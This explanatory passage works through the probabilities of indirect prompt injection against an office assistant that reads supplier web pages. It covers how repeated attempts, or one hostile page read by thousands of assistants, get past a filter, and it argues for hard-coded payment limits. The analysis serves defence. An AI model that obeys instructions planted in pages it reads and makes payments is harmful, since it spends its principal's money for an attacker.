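Suppose each attempt against the office assistant has a 20% chance of success, and a filter cuts this to 2%. If the attempts are independent, the filter raises the average number of attempts needed from five to 50. But over 200 attempts, the attacker still has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once with the filter in place, compared with near certainty without it.

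The filter's usefulness depends largely on how often the attacker can try. If the assistant opens the third supplier's page once a month, the attacker gets 12 attempts a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 93% without the filter and 22% with it. If an attacker instead publishes one page that 10,000 companies' assistants each read once, the filter reduces the expected number of hijacked assistants from 2,000 to 200, a large benefit even though the filter is far from perfect. The actual number could range from almost none for one page to thousands for another, because assistants that share a model and a filter also share their weaknesses.

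Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If the filter flags half of all attempts and the company blocks a source at its first alarm, the attacker has about a 4% chance of succeeding before being blocked. Blocking works only if the attacker can't easily return from another site or practise elsewhere, and if the company acts on alarms, which is difficult when most are false.

Narisetty and colleagues accept that filters and model training have value as one layer of a defence, but object to relying on them for a guarantee. They write that a defence that fails more often under repetition "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". Developers have come to similar conclusions about the problem as a whole. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company can't solve indirect injection once and move on.

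The objection matters most where one success would be unacceptable. If the office assistant can pay any amount to any account, cutting the attack success rate to 2% still leaves the company's whole balance at risk. A rule in code that allows only payments of up to £500 to approved suppliers would limit what an attacker could gain from each payment, and a daily cap would limit the total. Assuming the code and the supplier list are correct, an attacker can't get past these limits by trying repeatedly. The filter would still reduce how often the assistant makes unwanted payments within the limits.

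Rules about recipients or payments don't prevent many harms, such as an agent misreporting a price. Only a check on the content could catch that error, and if the check is a language model reading untrusted text, a persistent attacker may eventually get past it.
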